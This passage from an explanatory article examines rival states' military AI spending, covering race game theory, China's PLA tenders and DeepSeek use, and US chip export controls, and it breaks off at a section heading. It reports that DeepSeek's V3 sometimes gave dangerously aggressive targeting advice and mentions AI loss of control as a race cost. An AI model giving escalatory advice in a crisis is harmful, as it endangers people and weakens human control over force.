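# Military AI Investment by Rival States: Who Invests, What They Gain and What Restrains Them

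## What military AI is and when spending on it becomes a race

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising objects, ranking targets or steering a drone. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel buy large amounts of it, as do smaller powers such as Turkey and South Korea. Governments often justify this spending by pointing to a rival's. Many writers therefore call it an arms race, a term others reject, and worry that states will rush to field systems they have not properly tested.

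The definition above is based on what the software does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead counts any AI system that a state's military develops, operates or uses. That would include a payroll program with some machine learning in it, which the functional definition excludes. The functional definition is also imprecise, because people disagree about which tasks need judgement. Missiles have homed in on heat since the 1950s, and hardly anyone calls that AI.

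Armed forces use such software in four main ways. In intelligence work, programs sort satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted messages and flag the small part that deserves an analyst's attention. Decision-support systems gather and rank information, or propose targets, for a human who decides. Software also guides weapons. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to its target without a radio link, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In cyber operations, AI helps find weaknesses in an opponent's networks, and find and fix those in one's own.

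These uses overlap. A model that recognises artillery pieces can label video for an analyst, give a commander a ranked list of targets or guide a drone to the gun. Most of the legal and moral argument concerns the drone, because that use bears on human control, the requirement that a person make, or be able to stop, the decision to use force. States disagree about what satisfies that requirement. It is hard to say, for example, whether an officer who approves a machine's proposals every few seconds meets it.

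### What states expect to gain

Defence planners expect four advantages: speed, cheap numbers, better use of data and a smaller need for soldiers.

Speed matters because targets move. A gun crew that fires and drives off within five minutes is safe from an opponent who needs ten to spot the flash, identify the gun, find a battery in range and pass on the coordinates. Software can identify the gun and match it to a battery in seconds. But if both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both have less time to notice a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists shorter decision times in a crisis among the ways a race could make war more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger to a market crash, except that a crash costs only money, while autonomous weapons could escalate the violence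 before any human stepped in.

A modern fighter costs tens of millions of dollars and carries a pilot with years of training, so commanders hesitate to risk either. Aircraft flown by software can be cheap enough for commanders to accept heavy losses and to send more of them than a defender has missiles. Replicator, an American programme that aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, was based on this idea.

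Better use of data is the least visible of the four. Satellites and drones record far more than analysts can watch. Software can scan all of it, but people still have to check what it finds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the same problem in the civilian economy. Once machines can do the work cheaply, the human capacity to check it becomes scarce, and those who deploy the machines can profit from using unchecked output. A headquarters that receives a thousand proposed targets a day but has only enough officers to examine a hundred must either set the rest aside or act on them unchecked, when a mistake can kill people.

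Armies short of recruits have a simpler motive, which is to do the same work with fewer people. A remotely piloted drone needs at least one person for the whole flight, while software that handles the flying lets one operator supervise several aircraft. It also keeps soldiers further from the fighting, which may reduce both casualties and the political damage from a war.

Military AI that adds speed or numbers is worth most when the opponent has less of them. But AI that analyzes video nobody has time to watch, or makes up for a shortage of troops, would be worth buying even if no rival bought any. A good part of the spending could therefore grow without a race.

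### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argued in 2018 that AI is more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than like any weapon. It is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, which makes it hard to subject to arms control.

Cold War nuclear treaties covered silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites could see and inspectors could count, so a limit on launchers meant the same thing to both sides. Software is harder to verify. It can be copied for almost nothing, and a drone that a person steers can look exactly like one that steers itself. An overnight update can turn the first into the second. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the code, and no army wants to show an opponent code that would help them fool it.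 A treaty also cannot simply ban the underlying methods, because cars, warehouses and hospitals depend on them too. Chips are easier to track than programs, so proposals for monitoring the largest AI models usually start with data centres, but a small attack drone needs only modest hardware that anyone can buy.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the balance of power is hard to judge because tests of AI capability are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments can look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who is ahead, so each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Hidden cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state may not know that its rival has already compromised its systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that neither the diplomacy nor the technical means of verification are ready for such weapons.

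### Four kinds of money figure

Military AI systems are hard to count, and measuring spending instead is misleading too, because newspapers and ministers use the word "spending" for four different things. A budget request is what a government asks its legislature for. An appropriation is what the legislature grants, which can be more or less. A contract is an agreement with a supplier, and its headline figure is often the most the army may order over several years, of which it may order only a part. An outside estimate is an analyst's total of the budget lines, tenders and company reports that seem to concern AI.

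Spending figures for the same programme can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A defence ministry asks for 100 million to buy drones, and parliament grants 80 million. The ministry signs a contract that allows orders of up to 300 million over five years and places orders for 40 million in the first year. An analyst abroad, who includes the control stations and a share of the research budget, estimates 150 million. All five figures are correct, but adding any of them together would count the same drones twice.

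Comparing countries is harder still. The American figure of $54.6 billion for autonomous weapons is a budget request, while outsiders know about Chinese purchases largely from the army's public tenders, which leave out whatever it buys in secret. Even when both countries publish the same kind of figure, they may count different things. If a drone costs $10,000 and its guidance software $500, counting the whole drone makes the AI budget twenty times as large as counting only the software. Wages and parts also cost less in some countries, so the same amount of money buys more there. And where private firms develop the technology at their own expense and the army only buys a licence, much of the investment never appears in a defence budget.

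For these reasons, changes in one country's spending over time, measured using the same definition throughout, are more informative than a ranking of national totals. They are also more useful for judging whether rivals are reacting to each other.

### The security dilemma, with a worked example

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations make another feel less safe, so the other arms too, even if it has no quarrel with the first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the effect is strongest where nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. Military AI fits that description well, because software that finds missile launchers to protect a city can also find them for a surprise attack, and the neighbour has to plan for either.

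A simple game makes the logic precise. Two states each choose to be careful, testing a system thoroughly before fielding it, or fast, fielding it at once. The payoffs below are illustrative, and at first only their order matters. The left-hand column shows the payoffs in an ordinary race. The right-hand column shows them when an unreliable system also harms the state that rushes it, for example by shooting at its own troops or failing in its first battle.

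| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state, ordinary race | Payoff to the first state, when haste also harms the hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 | 3 |
| First fast, second careful | 4 | 2.5 |
| First careful, second fast | 1 | 1 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary race, a state does better by being fast whether it expects its rival to be careful (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or fast (2 rather than 1). Both states therefore go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because even a state certain that its rival will be careful gains by going fast.

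If the payoff for being fast against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5, each state does best to match its rival. It gets more from being careful if the rival is careful (3 rather than 2.5) and more from being fast if the rival is fast (2 rather than 1). This is called an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both sides careful or both fast, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

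If one state believes the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from care and 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, from haste. Care is therefore the better choice only when p exceeds two thirds. If haste did more harm and the 2.5 fell to 2, p would only need to exceed one half. Verification, meaning inspections or any other way of seeing what the rival does, works by raising p, so in the assurance game it can make care the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can help only if something else punishes the state it catches.

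The result depends on the example leaving the payoff for mutual haste at 2. Suppose haste lowered a state's payoff by 1.5 whatever the rival did. Mutual haste would then give only 0.5, so a state would prefer care even when facing a fast rival (1 against 0.5), and the problem would disappear. The assurance game arises when the harm from haste counts for less once the rival has also rushed, either because falling behind has become the greater danger or because the rival's haste has already done the damage.

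### What the formal models add

Recent models of races between states mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. The stakes in such races are larger than in a contest over drones, but the models show which assumptions lead to restraint and which lead to a race.

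Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the system or war. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, again invented numbers, the increase is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in an assurance game with two stable outcomes.

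In this model no cost c, however large, makes caution worthwhile against a rival who is already accelerating, because both sides will incur c anyway. The only open question is who comes first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from that situation. The state that deploys first pays I for the deployment and wins a prize V if the system proves safe, which happens with probability π. If it proves unsafe, leader and follower both suffer a disaster of size D. In the strictest version the follower wins nothing, so a state compares a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I from leading with −(1 − π)D from following. The disaster term is the same in both, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, regardless of D.

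If I = 10 and π = 0.5, the trigger is a prize of 20. But if D is 100, the leader breaks even only when the prize reaches 120, so a rational state deploys at an expected loss when the prize is between 20 and 120. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Doubling D to 200 leaves the trigger at 20 but moves the break-even point to 220, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone. A state that thinks its safety work is better than its rival's has even more reason to go first, because it believes that doing so protects the world.

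The result depends heavily on the follower getting nothing. If the follower received half the prize, the trigger would rise without limit and neither side would rush, which is why Tan favours treaties that share the gains. The result depends just as much on the options compared. In the model, the state chooses between deploying now and letting its rival deploy now, with the same chance of disaster either way. The model leaves out a third option, in which neither deploys for another year while safety research continues. Tan responds that RAND's game describes the moment before a race, while his own describes a race already under way. That distinction is reasonable, but a government in this position tends not to know whether its rival is about to deploy, and the model assumes that it is.

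The conclusions are more hopeful where one side's caution does reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and nil if it paused. Because a state that pauses may still win and so remove the danger for everyone, pausing can make sense even against a rival that races. The results depend on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Suppose the rivals are equally advanced, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. Above that, each pauses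 whatever the other does. When the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 per cent, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15 per cent figure is the weakest part of the argument. Roussel and colleagues infer it from surveys in which AI researchers guessed at the odds of very bad outcomes, and they concede that such surveys carry great uncertainty. Their paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The algebra still holds, but the reassuring upper region describes what governments would do if they held certain beliefs. The paper's evidence that they are coming to hold them consists of open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes.

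*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds time and secrecy to the analysis. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their systems while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone) is for both to race. At high risk, racing is not an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. In between, both racing and pacing (keeping level with safety) can be equilibria, as in a continuous version of the assurance game. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than it would by racing, 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit against 0.3448.

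Fudenberg and Koh's most useful result for military matters concerns hidden progress. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. For a range of intermediate risks, pacing survives only if the delay stays below a certain limit. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Hidden progress is a bigger problem with armies, because a company has to release a product to earn money from it, whereas an army may keep its best software secret until a war. More openness does not fully solve the problem. Tan points out that monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to winning, but that a state which sees its rival about to win may launch an unready system in desperation.

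Writers disagree about which game to start from when modelling an AI race. Roussel and colleagues respond to critics of a moratorium who in effect describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by carrying on whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt. They argue that the assumptions that make the race attractive (a decisive military prize, states that put survival first) also make it ruinous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time to a race game could create conditions for cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for races in capability and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe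 practices. One of its scenarios, in which two states negotiate over drones that kill without human confirmation, is a prisoner's dilemma because of the payoffs assigned to it.

We therefore need to know the payoffs, and for present-day military AI they differ from those in the AGI models. Tan's argument fits autonomous weapons poorly, though he mentions them as a further case to which it plausibly applies. An army that comes second with drones still has drones. A faulty targeting system kills that army's own soldiers, or civilians whose deaths it must answer for, without harming the rival equally, so the harm does not cancel out as it does in the AGI models. For these reasons, restraint should be easier for drones than for AGI. However, some of the buyers are at war, and for a state under attack, waiting can do more harm than almost any malfunction.

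### Whether "arms race" is the right name

An arms race, in the ordinary sense, means rivals building up forces in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. Showing that one is under way requires evidence of both the response and the extra speed.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that there was no evidence of an arms race. He said military spending on AI was too small a part of defence budgets to count as an abnormal build-up, and that a general-purpose technology does not fit the label well anyway. Horowitz's comparison with the combustion engine supports this view, since nobody calls the spread of lorries through twentieth-century armies an arms race. Even so, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues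 expect the race between the leading AI powers to intensify.

Those who still use the term "arms race" look at behaviour more than at budget shares. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that when one country develops a new military use of AI, others feel they must quickly match it, and compares the result to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable". They point to the exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and to the spread of AI that has proved effective in battle. This is good evidence that armies learn from wars but weaker evidence of a race, because an army that copies what worked in Ukraine may be responding to the war rather than to a rival's purchases.

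People disagree partly because they use one phrase for several contests. Companies compete to build the strongest models, governments compete for leadership in AGI, and armies buy drones and targeting software. Rendall and colleagues describe an American narrative of a race to AGI, including a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States concentrates on the most advanced models and China on spreading their use. If that is right, the two countries are not running the same race in AGI, but this does not show whether their armies are racing in drones.

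Calling military AI spending a race requires evidence that a state's programmes grew after its rival's did, in the same fields, and by more than falling prices, existing wars or a shortage of recruits can explain. Evidence that a government cut testing short because of what its rival was doing would be stronger still. Similar growth in states that face no strong rival would count against a race, as would planning papers whose reasons for the spending would hold even if the rival bought nothing. Speeches are weak evidence either way, because citing a threatening competitor helps defence ministers argue for larger budgets whether or not there is a race.

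Scharre warned that even without a race, belief in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing. This can happen in the worked game, where each state stays careful only while it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above two thirds. A government that hears every week that its rival is racing will lower that estimate.

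## China: what the army's public tenders show, and its need for American chips

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish no budget for AI, but in 2023 and 2024 PLA units posted thousands of public requests for AI-related software, sensors and services. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected those requests, along with notices announcing who had won contracts. These documents give the fullest public picture of what the PLA hopes to get from AI, but they show much less about what it already uses.

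### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders divide the modernisation of their army into three stages. Mechanization brings advanced machinery, informatization links the forces through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. The PLA calls war in this last stage intelligentized warfare. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes an army working on the second and third stages together. It gathers large amounts of data and wants AI to analyse them, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

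The PLA wants this speed for system destruction warfare, which the Pentagon considers China's likely main theory of how to fight. PLA planners see an opposing force as a system of sensors, communication links, command posts and weapons, and they hope to paralyse it by striking the parts on which the others depend. For example, if an air defence network has one command post and twenty launchers, destroying the command post or jamming its link to the launchers may leave all twenty without targets, whereas an attacker who goes after the launchers must find and destroy each one.

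Knowing where to strike is difficult because real networks have reserve posts and alternative links, and defenders move them and set out decoys. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, the PLA intends to use AI to find weak points by combining what its satellites, ships, aircraft and listening stations detect. This explains why so much of its public buying concerns data rather than weapons.

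Decision-support systems suit this plan, and the PLA has another reason to want them, which is that its leaders distrust their officers' judgement. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so hardly any serving officer has commanded in battle. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This creates a risk for human control, because an officer whose superiors doubt he can plan an attack is unlikely to notice when the software has planned it badly, and even less likely to overrule it when he has only minutes to decide.

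The part of China's demand for military AI that comes from distrust of its officer corps is weak evidence of an arms race, because that distrust has nothing to do with what the United States buys.

### What PLA units asked for

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that PLA units published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of purchasing documents, and the model also translated the texts. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. This first paper covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves out most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites.

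A request counted as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, so the total included requests for virtual-reality platforms, data collection and smart manufacturing. Many of these requests would not count as military AI under the narrower, functional definition. The figure of 9,000 shows how broad the PLA's interest is, but it is not a count of military AI projects.

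Most of the requests involve small budgets, and many set a deadline of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that PLA units are ordering prototypes to see what works and do not expect much from any single one. They found no requests for major weapons systems such as the large uncrewed aircraft that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025. Six months leaves little time for thorough testing, but prototypes are not yet in service, so the deadlines alone do not show that the PLA is rushing to field unsafe software. Many requests also require bidders to have at least three years of operating experience, a cautious rule that excludes some of the newest companies.

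Many of the requests concern the sea. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. PLA units asked for software that recognises vessels from sonar recordings, helps torpedoes home in on their targets and builds three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted models of ordinary ocean conditions, such as background noise, salinity and water temperature. Sound bends as it passes between layers of warmer and colder water, so a navy that can predict those layers can better judge where its sonar will detect something and where a submarine could hide. Fishing fleets and weather forecasters use the same data, but Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the buyer is the PLA. That assumption is reasonable for the collection as a whole but less certain for any one request.

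For space, PLA units sought algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit, detect when it leaves that orbit, work out its orientation and predict what equipment it carries. The tenders' wording can mislead, because the Chinese term for "target" can also mean any object a detection program looks for, and "algorithm" may refer only to orbital mechanics. The requests for tools to interfere with satellite communications are less ambiguous, and they fit the PLA's theory of victory, which starts with attacking the enemy's networks.

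Some of the most specific tenders concern deepfakes (fabricated video, images or sound that pass for real). One PLA unit wanted a system that would collect open-source material in at least ten languages into a library of samples, replace the faces and heads of people in videos, and generate new scenes with voices. Others asked for programs to detect such forgeries. A request for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet suggests that part of this demand is aimed at people inside China and does not come from rivalry with the United States.

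Other units asked for systems to direct forces. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such software could pass a target from a scout drone to a missile battery, and the published tenders don't make clear how much a person would decide. China has taken its own position on that question in the Geneva treaty talks. At the strategic level, PLA units wanted programs that use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension and help commanders plan a response.

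Probasco and colleagues worry most about misunderstanding. In a crisis, governments send signals by moving ships, calling off exercises or choosing their words, and they assume that people on the other side will interpret them. If Chinese commanders came to rely on software for that, it might classify a gesture meant to calm the crisis as preparation for an attack because the gesture resembled such preparation in the training data. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington and Beijing discuss the responsible use of decision-support systems, though they doubt the two would agree to anything binding.

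The emphasis on submarines and satellites shows that China is preparing for a war with the United States. It does not show that China buys AI because the Americans do, since American strength in submarines and satellites is older than either army's interest in machine learning. The tender study cannot show whether Chinese requests for a particular kind of system rose after an American programme for the same kind. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task or technique because too many were vague or mixed several purposes.

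### Who wins the contracts

The companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examines whom the PLA chose rather than what it requested. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years and identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one. It looks more closely at the 338 that won two or more, sorting them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "non-traditional vendors", which are companies that do not report state ownership.

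Non-traditional vendors make up 243 of the 338 repeat winners, almost three quarters, but state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties hold eleven of the top fifteen places. Money explains much of this difference.

| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Total listed value of contracts | Average listed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
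| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Non-traditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

There are many private firms, and they win about three small contracts each. Only one, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. The state-owned companies are few, but they win larger contracts more often, and they received about 63 per cent of the listed money awarded to repeat winners. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92.

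The results also depend on how McFaul and colleagues counted. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, where the parent was known. This moves the large state groups up the ranking, because it pools the wins of dozens of institutes. It also lowers their share of the number of organisations, because those institutes count as one. The study did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, so neither finding includes them.

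"Non-traditional" does not mean independent of the state either. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and provincial governments invested in it. The company sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. The government's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into defence work, was designed to produce such suppliers. So far they work alongside the state conglomerates and have not displaced them.

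The many small suppliers are a practical problem for the United States. American sanctions cover several of the large state groups, but not the vast majority of the private firms and research institutions in the study. Many of the universities work with American and European partners.

### How much money, and what a tender cannot show

Of the 2,857 award notices, 2,090 give a value, totaling $535.5 million over two years, or an average of about $256,000 per contract. If the remaining 767 had the same average value, the total would be about $730 million.

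An earlier CSET study gave a much larger figure, estimating from 2020 purchasing records that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is an outside estimate for the whole army, while the newer one adds up only the contracts that were public and listed a price, so the gap does not mean that spending fell. McFaul and colleagues did not attempt an annual total, so the $1.6 billion figure still circulates, although it predates ChatGPT and the PLA's first purchases of language models.

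Within a single collection of tenders, AI-related awards published by the PLA rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent. McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent, which does not match their counts. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average award was slightly smaller. One year's growth cannot show that spending was growing faster than it otherwise would have, and part of the increase may come from suppliers and buyers adding the word "intelligent" to things they already traded.

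The largest gap in the evidence is that tenders do not show whether the PLA uses the systems it orders. A request shows that some unit wanted a system, and an award shows that a company agreed to provide it. Neither shows whether the system worked, whether the unit kept it or whether any combat formation has it today. Public tenders also omit classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones. Leaving out secret programmes understates the PLA's capabilities, while treating every prototype as a capability overstates them.

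The work is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. They invite readers with questions to write to them. The disappearance of the requests also matters for the rivalry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer each side's progress stays hidden, and public tenders were one of the few ways outsiders could follow the PLA's progress.

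### DeepSeek and other commercial models

The PLA does not need to build its own language models, because Chinese companies publish good ones that anyone can download. The best known come from DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed three years of procurement documents for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) and reported that the PLA had also sought models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

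In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek model to support propaganda and psychological operations. Most of these tasks involve sorting and writing text, which language models do well. Commanding vehicles is much harder, and a request for such a system does not prove that one exists.

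*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington institute, found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's purchasing platform, which posts around 25,000 a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that sells computers built mainly on processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

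DeepSeek appeals to Chinese military researchers because it is Chinese, so no foreign supplier can withdraw it, and because it needs less computing power than its rivals. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology estimated that training it takes about 40 per cent less energy than training systems comparable to GPT-4, the American model of 2023. Other Chinese researchers wrote that its small size, about an eighth of GPT-4's, would let it run on drones. An aircraft or vehicle that carries its own model can keep working when an opponent jams its link to headquarters. The comparisons with GPT-4 are uncertain because OpenAI has never published the model's size or the energy used to train it.

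### Doubts inside the PLA

Some of the same literature criticises DeepSeek's models. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy judged R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning, too large for small vehicles in the field. They described V3 as more compact and found it better suited to such vehicles but weaker at reasoning. The full versions of V3 and R1 are the same size, so the comparison probably concerns cut-down versions. According to Cheung and Lau, V3 also sometimes produced unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In a crisis, such advice pushes the user towards escalation.

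Evaluators at defence research institutes raised a different objection, that the tests themselves are weak. Response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the samples were too small to support firm conclusions. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a system that passes 20 trials without an error might still fail about one time in seven. Showing that it fails less than one time in a hundred would take about 300 trials without a failure. A prototype ordered on a three-month deadline is unlikely to get that many trials in conditions that resemble battle.

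Other writers fear that an enemy could study openly published code, tamper with it or extract data through it. They also worry that commanders would receive recommendations whose reasoning nobody could trace, which would weaken human oversight and make it unclear who was responsible for a killing. Supporters of DeepSeek respond by proposing verification across several parties, watermarks that trace a model's origin, and strict checks on who may use it. Watermarks and access checks help against theft and tampering but do little about an untampered model that gives bad advice, which was the artillery academy's complaint.

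It is unclear how far these doubts restrain the PLA. Academics and engineers raise them in journals and conference papers, often in the same articles that recommend adoption, and usually conclude that the PLA should proceed with more testing and a person in the loop. Commanders may follow or ignore that advice. The tenders show that the PLA is still buying, and there is no public evidence of a PLA unit refusing a system because it had failed a safety test, or skipping a test because of American progress.

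### How the American chip controls work

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and the leading ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. McFaul and Bresnick make the military case for these restrictions. Commercial laboratories, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models, and many of those models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. The PLA then uses the models. Slowing the laboratories should therefore slow the PLA's progress in AI, even if the PLA uses no Nvidia chips itself.

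Washington has repeatedly changed the rules to close gaps. The first version set performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed products that fell just below them. A year later Washington tightened the thresholds and extended the restrictions to companies abroad whose headquarters are in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the Trump administration declined to enforce it, which left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia's chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore.

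In December 2025 President Trump also eased the controls on direct sales, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful processor though no longer its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions that followed in January 2026. Officials would review each application instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips routed through American territory also incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Washington kept its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, citing their possible military use, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported.

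Licences, sales and deliveries then differed widely, so neither licences nor sales show how many chips China received. Reuters reported that by May 2026 Washington had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD for Chinese companies. Yet in July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October.

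Many of the chips still did not reach their buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt would last.

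Two days later a new American rule took effect, covering rented computing power as well as exports. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to foreign data centres supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export rules, says it aims to stop companies from using such access to get round the existing limits. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses the controlled chips to give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

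National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Companies that already rent out more than that to Chinese clients have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop serving them. Commercial uses such as social media are exempt, according to Mint, so officials must judge what a Chinese customer actually does with a rented chip.

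### Whether the controls hold back the army

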